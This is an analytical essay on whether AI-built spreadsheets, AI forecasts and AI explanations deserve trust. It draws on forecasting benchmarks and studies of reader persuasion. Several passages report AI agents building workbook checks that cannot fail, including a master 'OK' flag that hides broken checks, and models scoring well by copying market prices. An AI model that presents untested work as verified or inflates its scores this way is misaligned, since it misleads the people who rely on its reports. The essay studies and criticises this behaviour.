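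The conversation that led to the workbook is harder to recover than the formulas. If the manager told the chatbot that her 8% was before losses, a director who opens the workbook may never learn that. Anthropic stores Excel chats in the user's browser, not on its servers, and does not sync them between devices. Companies can retrieve sessions through a separate compliance system if they have enabled it. An earlier Anthropic help page described an optional "Claude Log" tab that recorded actions in the workbook itself, which would be more useful to a colleague who receives only the file. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* says that spreadsheet chats stay separate from the user's main ChatGPT history.

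All three companies tell users to review the output. Microsoft also advises against using Copilot for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance. Following this advice would exclude much of what people do in Excel.

### How often are the workbooks right?

Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, tested several language models on spreadsheet tasks in 2025. ICAEW's *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets* (2025) reports that the best got only about two-thirds of the tasks right, and that Copilot came near the bottom. The models could now solve a logic puzzle from Thorne's 2023 study, but failed when he kept the idea and changed the names and setting. He concluded that his earlier paper had probably been in their training data. His ranking is out of date, since Copilot users can now choose between newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

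Gupta, van Rensburg and colleagues ran a more realistic test in *Validating Generative AI (Claude-in-Excel Add-in)* (November 2026). They had Claude rebuild four published models of whether medical treatments are worth their cost, three times each, from the original articles. The formulas were generally sound and traceable, and Claude extracted over 90% of the inputs correctly. But some mistakes were critical, including wrong survival parameters, and Claude was inconsistent in, for example, discounting and the length of the model's time steps. Its estimates of the extra years of healthy life that a treatment provides were at best 66% accurate. An experienced modeller needed four to eight hours to refine each model with further prompts.

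So more than 90% of a workbook's inputs can be right and the answer can still be poor. In the revenue example, misreading one of the three inputs changes the result from £11.15m to £12.60m.

The most demanding test is *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026), which tested more than 20 AI agents on building 101 financial models from scratch. The hardest task would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, a coding tool, passed 16% of the tasks.

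That number reflects a strict standard, under which a workbook had to get every answer right and also satisfy nearly all of more than 100 other criteria, some as minor as aligning numbers to the right. On numerical accuracy alone, the best agent succeeded on 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above, and on 45% of the hardest group. This measure is also strict, because one task has 130 questions and a single wrong answer fails it. Poeltl and colleagues report no human results on the same tasks, so their findings do not show that AI-written workbooks are worse than hand-built ones.

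Vendors' figures can look much better. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87.3% on its internal investment-banking benchmark, up from 43.7% for GPT-5. But a model can have a high average score and still produce few usable workbooks. In *MBABench-2.0*, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 90.1 out of 100 at its highest effort setting, on a scale where returning the input file unchanged would score about 50.

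For someone reading a finished workbook, the kinds of error matter more than the scores. As agents improve, broken formulas become rarer, but misreadings do not. Poeltl and colleagues examined every numerically wrong attempt. Among those by the Claude and GPT agents, 85% failed because the agent misread the instructions or lacked professional judgement, and 13% because it built or delivered the model badly. For the weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%.

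In one task, seven agents reported a balance of 933.6 million when the question asked for that year's cash movement, which was 26.4 million. Other agents calculated staff pay as a full month's salary twice a month. Someone checking the formulas one by one could miss errors like these, because each formula does what its author meant. To notice the mistake, the reader has to compare the workbook with the original request, which may be in someone else's chat history.

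Faulty work can also produce a right answer. One of the Claude workbooks that Yen and colleagues examined added up the wrong four quarters but still arrived at the expected value because the quarterly figures were similar. The only agent to answer all 130 questions in the long task entered its dates and ten-year horizon as fixed values, and its model broke when key inputs changed substantially.

Many of the workbooks also contain checks that cannot fail. In one, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. Dozens of workbooks had a master flag that could show "OK" while some of the checks it summarised were broken. In one by Grok 4.6, the flag counted only cells containing the word "FAIL", so it missed cells with error messages. A hurried reader will probably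 look at the flag and not at how it works, so in these cases the workbook's openness can make an untested figure look tested.

*SpreadsheetArena* (2026) ranks models by which of their spreadsheets people prefer. Experts who reviewed the finance spreadsheets found that even highly ranked models did not reliably follow good professional practice, which is another reason to be cautious about judging a spreadsheet by its appearance.

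Here is what the director could find out about the manager's £11.15m in each case:

| What the director wants to know | Hand-built spreadsheet | Forecast in prose | AI-written workbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the 8% come from? | Visible only if the manager left a note | Visible only if the reply gives a source or repeats her prompt | Visible only if the file has a source note; the chat may be out of reach |
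| How do growth and losses combine? | Visible in the formulas | Visible only if the reply includes working or code | Visible in the formulas, but not where the cell holds a pasted result |
| What if losses double? | Change one cell | Rerun the code if there is any; otherwise ask again, and other assumptions may change too | Change one cell, unless the result is hardwired |
| Would a repeat give the same figure? | Recalculation would; a second builder might not | Often something close, sometimes a different conclusion | Recalculation would; a second request might produce a different workbook |
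| Did anyone test it? | Visible only if the manager recorded her tests | A model's assurance is weak evidence | Checks are visible, but some of them cannot fail |

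## How accurate AI forecasts are, and how much trust that earns

A director who cannot inspect how the manager's £11.15m figure was produced may still be right to believe it. People plan weddings around weather forecasts without seeing the equations, because forecasters publish every day and are usually about right. If AI forecasts have a similar record, a board can rely on them without mistaking a projection for a fact.

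### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Then average the squares. Suppose the sales manager made three forecasts last year:

| Forecast | Probability | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest client will renew | 90% | It renewed | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
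| A rival will cut its prices | 20% | It did not | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| The new warehouse will open on time | 70% | It opened late | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

Her average is 0.18, where perfect foresight scores 0 and answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so she did somewhat better than if she had always answered 50%. Squaring penalises misplaced confidence heavily. If she had been certain about the warehouse, that forecast would have scored 1 and her average would have been 0.35, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

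### Level with the superforecasters

The best-known test of AI forecasters is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Both estimate the probabilities of events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

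The institute, which runs the test, issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset" questions, such as whether a measure of expected US inflation would be higher in a year's time. A program generates these from public data series. The other half are "market" questions, such as whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. These come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data.

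The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 against the superforecasters, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were around 0.15. The data are too weak to tell the systems and the superforecasters apart, which does not prove that they are equally accurate. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters, but the institute cautions that the margins of error overlap substantially.

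*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. It extended the trend and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, but they did so a little earlier.

The institute now publishes an index from 0 to 100, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. The manager's 0.18 would be about 58. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the index scores as they stood in October, and the last column converts them back:

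| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Always answering 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

Harford points out that ordinary people and untuned models are both much closer to guessing than to perfection. Even the scores in the top two rows leave plenty of room for error. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who rated every event either 89% or 11% likely would also average about 0.097, and the less likely outcome would happen about one time in nine. A board that treats such a forecast as settled trusts it too much, even if the forecaster is very good.

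### A human score from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific enough to check.

Good Judgment's main complaint is that the human score dates from a single round in July 2024. The AI systems answer different questions today, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. GPT-4.5, for example, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so Bastani and colleagues could compare them only through other models whose questions overlapped, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss and revise them.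 It also says that teams have consistently beaten individuals in research.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in mid-October that it was still gathering human forecasts. The forecasting site Metaculus has compared AI systems with people more recently. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935, so the lead could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Good Judgment cited their "large margin" on Metaculus to support its own case, but that argument no longer works. Even so, four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot.

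All this matters less to an organisation than to the competitors. A board's alternative to an AI forecast is usually the sales manager's forecast, and rarely one from a team of superforecasters who discuss and update their answers. How much trust a forecast deserves also depends on how accurate it is, not on who else would have done better.

The second objection, that the questions are unrepresentative, matters more. Good Judgment notes that the institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is of little use to decision-makers. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous author, gives the objection some support in *The Copier Line*. For half of ForecastBench's market questions, the market already put the probability within five percentage points of 0 or 100, which left little to forecast.

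But the dataset questions, which Good Judgment rates less highly, look rather like routine business questions. A sales department might ask about its own orders, "Will this series be higher in three months than it is now?" AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May 2026, and by July, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking.

### Copying the market price

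On market questions, the systems competing for the top of the leaderboard can see the market's probability as it stood about ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Copying the market is a sensible way to score well, because prediction markets are accurate, but a good score obtained this way is little evidence that the model can forecast. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not mention the problem.

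In August, Dominus compared AI forecasts with market prices, using 423,396 forecasts on market questions with known outcomes. A forecaster who submitted the displayed market price unchanged would have scored 70.93 on the market half of the index. Of 527 AI entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once the analysis allowed for the number of entries tested.

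Cassi's system scored 5.67 points above the copying line and the superforecasters 4.67 points above it. Both pass a statistical test if considered alone, which Dominus thinks is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That reasoning is sound for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had come top on much the same data.

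The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster and a good market should often agree. ForecastBench offers a more telling comparison by running its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely above guessing, and 68.1 with it.

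These models had no search tools or news, so 51.5 understates what a current chatbot with web access could do. But there is no market price for the manager's revenue three years from now, and she cannot assume that a system that forecasts well when given a market price will also forecast well without it.

The pattern is similar for interest rates, which do have market prices. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's decisions. The AI system did as well as the market and, according to its written explanation for one meeting, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says good forecasters can improve on the market, and reports that its superforecasters held at 100% before the September 2025 rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. The difference is small. If the market was at 92%,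 its Brier score was 0.0064 against the superforecasters' 0, and it would take many such meetings to show a difference in skill.

Dominus also found that the published scores change over time. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quoted the superforecasters' score on market questions as 80.3, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. The index depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen by 37%. April's 80.3 therefore can't be compared directly with an AI score from August.

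### From yes-or-no questions to budgets

Organisations mostly want forecasts of amounts, such as next year's revenue, the number of staff to hire or the cost of a building. ForecastBench has so far used only yes-or-no questions, although the institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026. The manager could turn her figure into a yes-or-no question, such as whether revenue will pass £11 million, but a system that answers such questions well might still be poor at estimating how far above or below £11 million revenue will be, which she needs for the budget.

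Many of the questions organisations ask are also conditional, such as what sales will be if the company opens a second warehouse. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them, apparently because they did not fully grasp the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average person.

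Even a good conditional forecast may not answer the board's question. A company tends to open a warehouse when it already expects sales to grow, so sales will probably be higher in the cases where it opens one, whether or not the warehouse helps. The board needs a causal forecast, which estimates the difference the warehouse itself would make. Alexander describes one possible approach, in which an AI system forecasts many combinations of circumstances and then compares those that differ only in the decision. At least one company tries something like this, but he knows of no studies of how well it works. The institute is testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which a company cannot do with its own decisions.

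This also makes plans hard to score. If the board decides against the warehouse, nobody will find out whether the forecast for opening it was right. The leisure club's committee could likewise observe only the future in which it did not buy the equipment, and its model ran to 2050. Weather forecasters and superforecasters earned their reputations by making many forecasts and seeing the results soon afterwards. A five-year plan gets one result, after five years, and by then the company will probably have changed the plan.

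A good average score can also hide a subject on which forecasters are regularly wrong. Alexander's example is AI progress, which he says top human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. He cites their summer 2026 estimate that AI had only a 5% chance that year of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous questions in mathematics. One miss at 5% would prove little, since such events should happen one time in twenty, but a run of misses in the same direction suggests a bias. Forecasts for a company in a fast-changing market may have a similar bias, which the company could not detect from a benchmark.

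### What GPT-4o did with a column of returns

Financial forecasts are a closer match to a budget, because they predict amounts and the outcomes are known quickly. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o. That model is now more than two years old, so the sizes of the errors are out of date, but the paper is still useful as a list of errors to look for.

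In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the model twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank the stocks for the following week. It favoured the recent winners, as did people who had entered the same contests. But recent winners in these contests tended to fall back, so on average the stocks the model ranked higher did worse than those it ranked lower. The model's average reported confidence was 73%, and the researchers found no evidence that taking this confidence into account made the forecasts more accurate.

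They then asked the model to forecast the next month's return for 10,000 randomly chosen combinations of stock and month. The past returns they supplied averaged 1.4% a month, and the returns that followed averaged 1.15%, but the model's forecasts averaged 2.2%. Compounded over a year, that is a forecast of about 30% against an actual return of about 15%. The forecasts were too high partly because the model hardly ever predicted a loss.

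It did better at estimating its uncertainty. When asked for a range with an 80% chance of containing the return, it gave ranges that contained it 76.9% of the time. Finance chiefs in an earlier survey did much worse, giving ranges that missed far too often. Ranges taken directly from past returns would have done slightly better than the model's, containing the return 79.0% of the time.

Stock returns are a harsh test of extrapolation because they are close to unpredictable. A company's sales usually resemble last year's, so a model that extended the recent sales trend would often be roughly right. Optimism is more worrying in a budget forecast, and it would be hard to notice because the manager who asks for the forecast may well be optimistic too.

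Asking a second model as a precaution may add less than it seems to, because two models that make the same mistake can look like two independent opinions. When Chen and colleagues repeated their questions about the whole stock market with a version of Claude, its answers had a correlation of 0.78 with ChatGPT's, and it gave similar extra weight to recent returns.

### Reports and analysis

Besides producing numbers, planning requires someone to decide what to look at, notice what matters and write it up. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks of this kind from the research group Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard the group expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task.

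Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, with an average of 82%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre at the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A polished report can easily hide these weaknesses, because a reader who was not involved in the analysis does not know which findings it left out. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so a manager cannot rely on a model to choose impartially between its own plan and a colleague's.

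The test is small. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round in October that had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch's researchers are also demanding readers, so a report could fall short of their standard and still be good enough for many offices.

The two leading models got roughly the same overall score on Epoch's index of AI benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's real work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported 65% for both of the leaders at that time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. If the two rounds are comparable, one company's next version improved by 17 points and the other's did not improve. A manager cannot safely infer how good a report will be from the model's benchmark scores or from how its predecessor did.

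### A tuned system and a single reply

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system, which tied with the superforecasters, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final one. The system's record reflects this whole procedure, which a manager doesn't use when she types a question into a chatbot, even if the chatbot runs one of the same models.

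In Harford's figures, specialised AI forecasting systems beat ordinary models by nearly eight index points on public questions, which is more than the gap between superforecasters and ordinary people. Alexander estimates that ordinary models are only about six months behind, so any particular figure will soon be out of date. But building a specialised system doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. In the Metaculus contest, the team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points per question behind them. Knowing that an AI forecasting system produced a forecast is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy unless we also know which system it was and how it has done on similar questions.

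Suppose the manager asks a chatbot whether her largest client will renew, and it replies "about 70% likely". If 17 of the company's last 20 large clients renewed, 85% is a reasonable starting point, and she should lower it only if the reply contains a reason she had not considered, such as news that the client is in financial trouble. A specialised system would look for such news more thoroughly. But its record comes from forecasting public events, where it could search newspapers and often start from a market price, and there may be little public information about whether one client will renew a contract.

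## Why a fluent answer is believed on first reading

When the sales manager reads a chatbot's reply that her largest client is "about 70% likely" to renew, she usually has only that reply to go on. She may believe it more readily if it is long and confident, or if it includes exact figures, a chart or reasons. Anyone can add these features without adding evidence, but people pay attention to them because they often carry some real information.

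Spreadsheets and AI prose both contain exact figures. Charts come mostly from spreadsheets, although chatbots can draw them. Length, confident wording and an attached explanation are features of prose, and the leisure club's workbook had almost none of them. An AI-written workbook can have all five features, because it usually comes with a message describing what the system did.

### Exact figures

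The manager's spreadsheet gives third-year revenue of £11,145,126. Her growth rate is a guess, and changing it by two percentage points moves the result by about £600,000, so the board learns nothing from most of those digits.

People tend to read exactness as confidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and his colleagues. In the first, volunteers thought that someone who answered a geography question with 20.85 miles was more confident than someone who answered 21 miles. In the second, a price-guessing game, volunteers preferred advisers who suggested prices like $63 to those who suggested prices like $60.

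Taking precision as a sign of accuracy is sensible with human advisers. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision was a clue to their confidence beyond what they reported. Someone who says $63 probably has a reason for not saying $60. But a spreadsheet shows as many digits as the cell format allows, however rough the inputs.

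People may already give less weight to precision when it comes from a computer. In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) asked 112 people to estimate what retailers pay for a DVD drive that sells for either $30 or $29.75. When a retailer supplied the price, estimates were closer to the precise price ($4.70 below it) than to the round one ($8.20 below). When a computer program supplied it, the gaps were $8.10 and $7.60, which was not a reliable difference. Zhang and Schwarz explain that we expect a person, but not a program, to choose a level of detail for a reason.

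However, the retailer gave one shop's price, while the program gave an average over three shops. Averages often come out at odd amounts, so $29.75 may have seemed less informative for that reason alone. Each group also had fewer than 30 people, so the result needs more support.

A chatbot is software that talks like a colleague, so it is unclear whether it counts as a person or a program here. In *When do you trust AI?*, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) found across five studies that people responded more favourably to precise information from AI, apparently because they trusted it more. This suggests that a manager would find "71.3% likely" more convincing than "about 70%", although the extra digits would probably mean nothing.

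A figure's precision also has to seem relevant to the question to influence people's estimates. In another of Zhang and Schwarz's experiments, people guessed a basketball player's shooting percentage after being told that the league's fifth-ranked player made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. The precise figure raised guesses for the eighth-ranked player from 41.0% to 47.3%, but made no reliable difference for the player ranked 108th. If forecasts work the same way, an exact figure for this year's revenue should affect a board's expectations for next year more than those for 2050.

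### Charts

An experiment thirty years later seemed to support the accountant's remark to Steven Levy that things carry more weight in graphs. In *Blinded with science*, Tal and Wansink (2014) tested whether a trivial graph makes people more likely to believe a claim about a drug. According to Mic's *Want to Change Someone's Mind?*, 67% of participants believed the claim when they read it as text, and 97% did when a simple graph repeated it.

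Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tried four times to replicate the study and could not. They also considered that the chart in the original study may have helped people judge how well the drug worked. If so, those who saw the chart believed the claim more because they understood it better, not because of reification.

So there is little reason to think that adding a chart by itself makes a projection more believable. A chart can still mislead through what it plots, as the club's did, but a table of the same numbers would have misled too. Tables may themselves make numbers more believable, because a guess in a grid looks just like an audited balance, but this is conjecture.

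### Length and confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues tested both with 301 people, using answers from three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). In the first experiment, 122 people judged answers with the models' ordinary explanations and generally overestimated how likely the answers were to be right.

People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong answer chosen at random, they assigned the higher probability to the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than others.

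In the second experiment, the researchers varied the stated confidence and length of the explanations shown to another 179 people. The explanations began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The long versions were typically 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People believed the longer explanations more, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

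People believed an answer much less when the model said it was not sure, so they do not simply defer to anything a computer writes. In a simulation, the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. These judgements were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers to the questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

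Numbers can make an answer more believable, just as fluent wording can. In an experiment with an earlier kind of AI system, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that showing people the system's confidence score made them follow it more often when the score was above 80%. Without the scores, they trusted the system about equally whether its confidence was high or low.

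So the manager would probably respond sensibly to a chatbot's stated uncertainty if it were accurate. But in the trivia tests of *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, most of the language models were overconfident, while Claude Sonnet was underconfident. A manager who discounted every confident reply by the same amount would therefore trust some models too little and others too much.

### An explanation attached to the answer

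Chatbots seldom give an answer without some supporting detail. To find out what the detail does, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard questions each, with two possible answers to every question. An invented AI system called Theta supplied an answer, which was wrong half the time. It came with an explanation, with links to sources, with both or with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

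| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement in both columns. People rated justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right answers, at about 5.5 out of 7.

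Adding an explanation to Theta's wrong answers also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 65% to 28%. The manager, for example, might not ask whether the 8% already accounts for departing customers.

Sources had a better effect, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. Invented links would presumably do harm.

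Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South America's people in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. Some readers evidently noticed the contradictions, but most still accepted the answer.

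In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people could sometimes check an answer by following a link. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not check the answer, which is roughly a director's position. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and split them into five groups of 25. Each participant judged whether eight AI answers to science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

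| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, all four kinds of explanation raised the share of correct judgements. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. These results are more favourable to explanations than the researchers' conclusion that one-sided arguments and model reasoning are "persuasive but not informative" and increase false trust.

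People shown an argument for the answer accepted about four more wrong answers in every hundred. But each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so a difference that small could easily be chance. The seven-point fall among people shown arguments for and against could also be chance.

Explanations seemed to help people with partial knowledge. Among those who thought they might solve a problem given more time, an argument for the answer raised the share of correct judgements from 47.4% to 61.0%. Those who said they already knew the answer did slightly better without the argument. A sales manager is probably closer to the first group, because she knows her market but not the future.

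People also misjudged what explained the AI's answer. A different model had written arguments for the answer afterwards, and people rated these as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it. They rated the original model's reasoning as the least helpful.

### How often the system is right

In both experiments, the AI was wrong half the time. Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions across a range of difficulty, so that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right only about half the time. Such a high error rate suits a study of how people react to mistakes, but it also makes people look more gullible than they may be, because someone used to a chatbot that is usually right will trust it too much in a test where it is often wrong.

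Suppose that Theta had been right 90% of the time, and that people had agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Without sources, the share of questions they answered correctly would have been:

Answer only: 0.9 × 67.2% + 0.1 × 21.8% ≈ 62.7%

With an explanation: 0.9 × 78.2% + 0.1 × 17.2% ≈ 72.1%

The explanation would have improved people's accuracy by more than nine points. (Even in the actual experiment, accuracy rose by about three points, from 44.5% to 47.7%.) But someone who accepted all of Theta's answers would have been right 90% of the time, so these readers would have believed Theta too little.

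A rise in belief is not enough to establish over-belief. Participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues went along with the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of the same cases, so they would have done better to defer. This is only an illustration, because the agreement rates would probably change if the questions were easier. For a question like whether one client will renew, nobody knows how often the chatbot is right, so nobody can tell whether the manager believes its reply too much.

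Explanations do not always raise belief either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested AI advice on about 200 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 when the advice came with an explanation of the system's uncertainty, 5.70 with an explanation of its verdict, and 5.78 with no explanation. They also reported relying on the AI to a similar extent in all three cases. They were more confident when the system's certainty was high, which fits the finding that people respond to how sure an adviser seems.

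### Explaining an energy forecast

Quiz answers are very different from budgets. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of actual forecasts, although language models stood in for human readers. A conventional forecasting program predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote short narratives explaining each prediction. The same two models then judged how far off the predictions were, with or without a narrative.

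The narratives made no reliable difference to accuracy. In one test, the models judged 45.0% of the forecasts correctly without a narrative, 47.9% with the right narrative and 45.8% with a narrative written for a different week. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. The wrong narrative raised confidence about as much as the right one, which suggests that having any explanation at all made the models more confident. But both increases were small, and the one for the wrong narrative was just small enough to be chance.

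The effect was larger when the researchers corrupted the inputs so that past electricity use looked too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The models identified 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without narratives, but only 15% with them. The narratives had explained the distorted inputs as though they made sense.

Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be misled even more than the models were, but they didn't test people. The result applies more directly to a company that uses one language model to screen another system's forecasts. For human readers, it is a reason to test explanations on bad forecasts as well as typical ones. When the inputs were sound, the models correctly accepted 98.3% of forecasts with a narrative and 95.0% of those without one, so a test on sound inputs alone would have made the narratives look harmless.

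### Executives and Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, tested how AI advice affected forecasts by about 300 managers and executives. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, gives the details. Participants saw a chart of the AI chipmaker Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some to consult ChatGPT alone and the others to discuss the stock in small groups without ChatGPT. Afterwards, everyone could revise their forecast.

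| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Forecasts with decimals | More common | Less common |
| Accuracy after revising | Worse than before | Better than before |

The accuracy result made the headlines but is the weakest of the three. All 300 forecasters predicted the same share price, so the experiment measured accuracy against only one outcome. If Nvidia's shares had risen sharply that month, the same forecasts could have made the ChatGPT group look more accurate than the peer groups. A better test would need forecasts of many stocks over many months, not just more executives.

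Executives who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic in their forecasts, while those who talked to colleagues became less optimistic. This result doesn't depend on what the share price did later. The increase in optimism after using ChatGPT is consistent with Chen and colleagues' tests, in which GPT-4o's stock forecasts were optimistic. The executives' version of ChatGPT had no live market data, so it may have been extending an old trend.

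The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence. That is reasonable when people choose their own numbers, because precision and confidence tend to go together. But an executive who copied a figure such as $142.35 from ChatGPT would also have given decimals, without necessarily being more confident in the forecast.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several causes, including an authority bias in which the detail and confidence of ChatGPT's replies impressed the executives. The experiment cannot separate this from the other causes because no third group read a human analyst's report alone or simply thought again. Some of the $7.31 difference between the groups may come from the moderating effect of conversation, and some from reading a detailed case for the stock, whoever wrote it.

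### The same advice from a person or a machine

An experimenter could isolate the effect of the source by giving three comparable boards the same £11.15m figure with the same reasons, and telling one that it was the manager's estimate, another that it came from her spreadsheet and the third that it came from an AI system. Zhang and Schwarz's DVD drive experiment made a similar comparison between a person and a simple program, and the precise figure had more influence when it came from the person.

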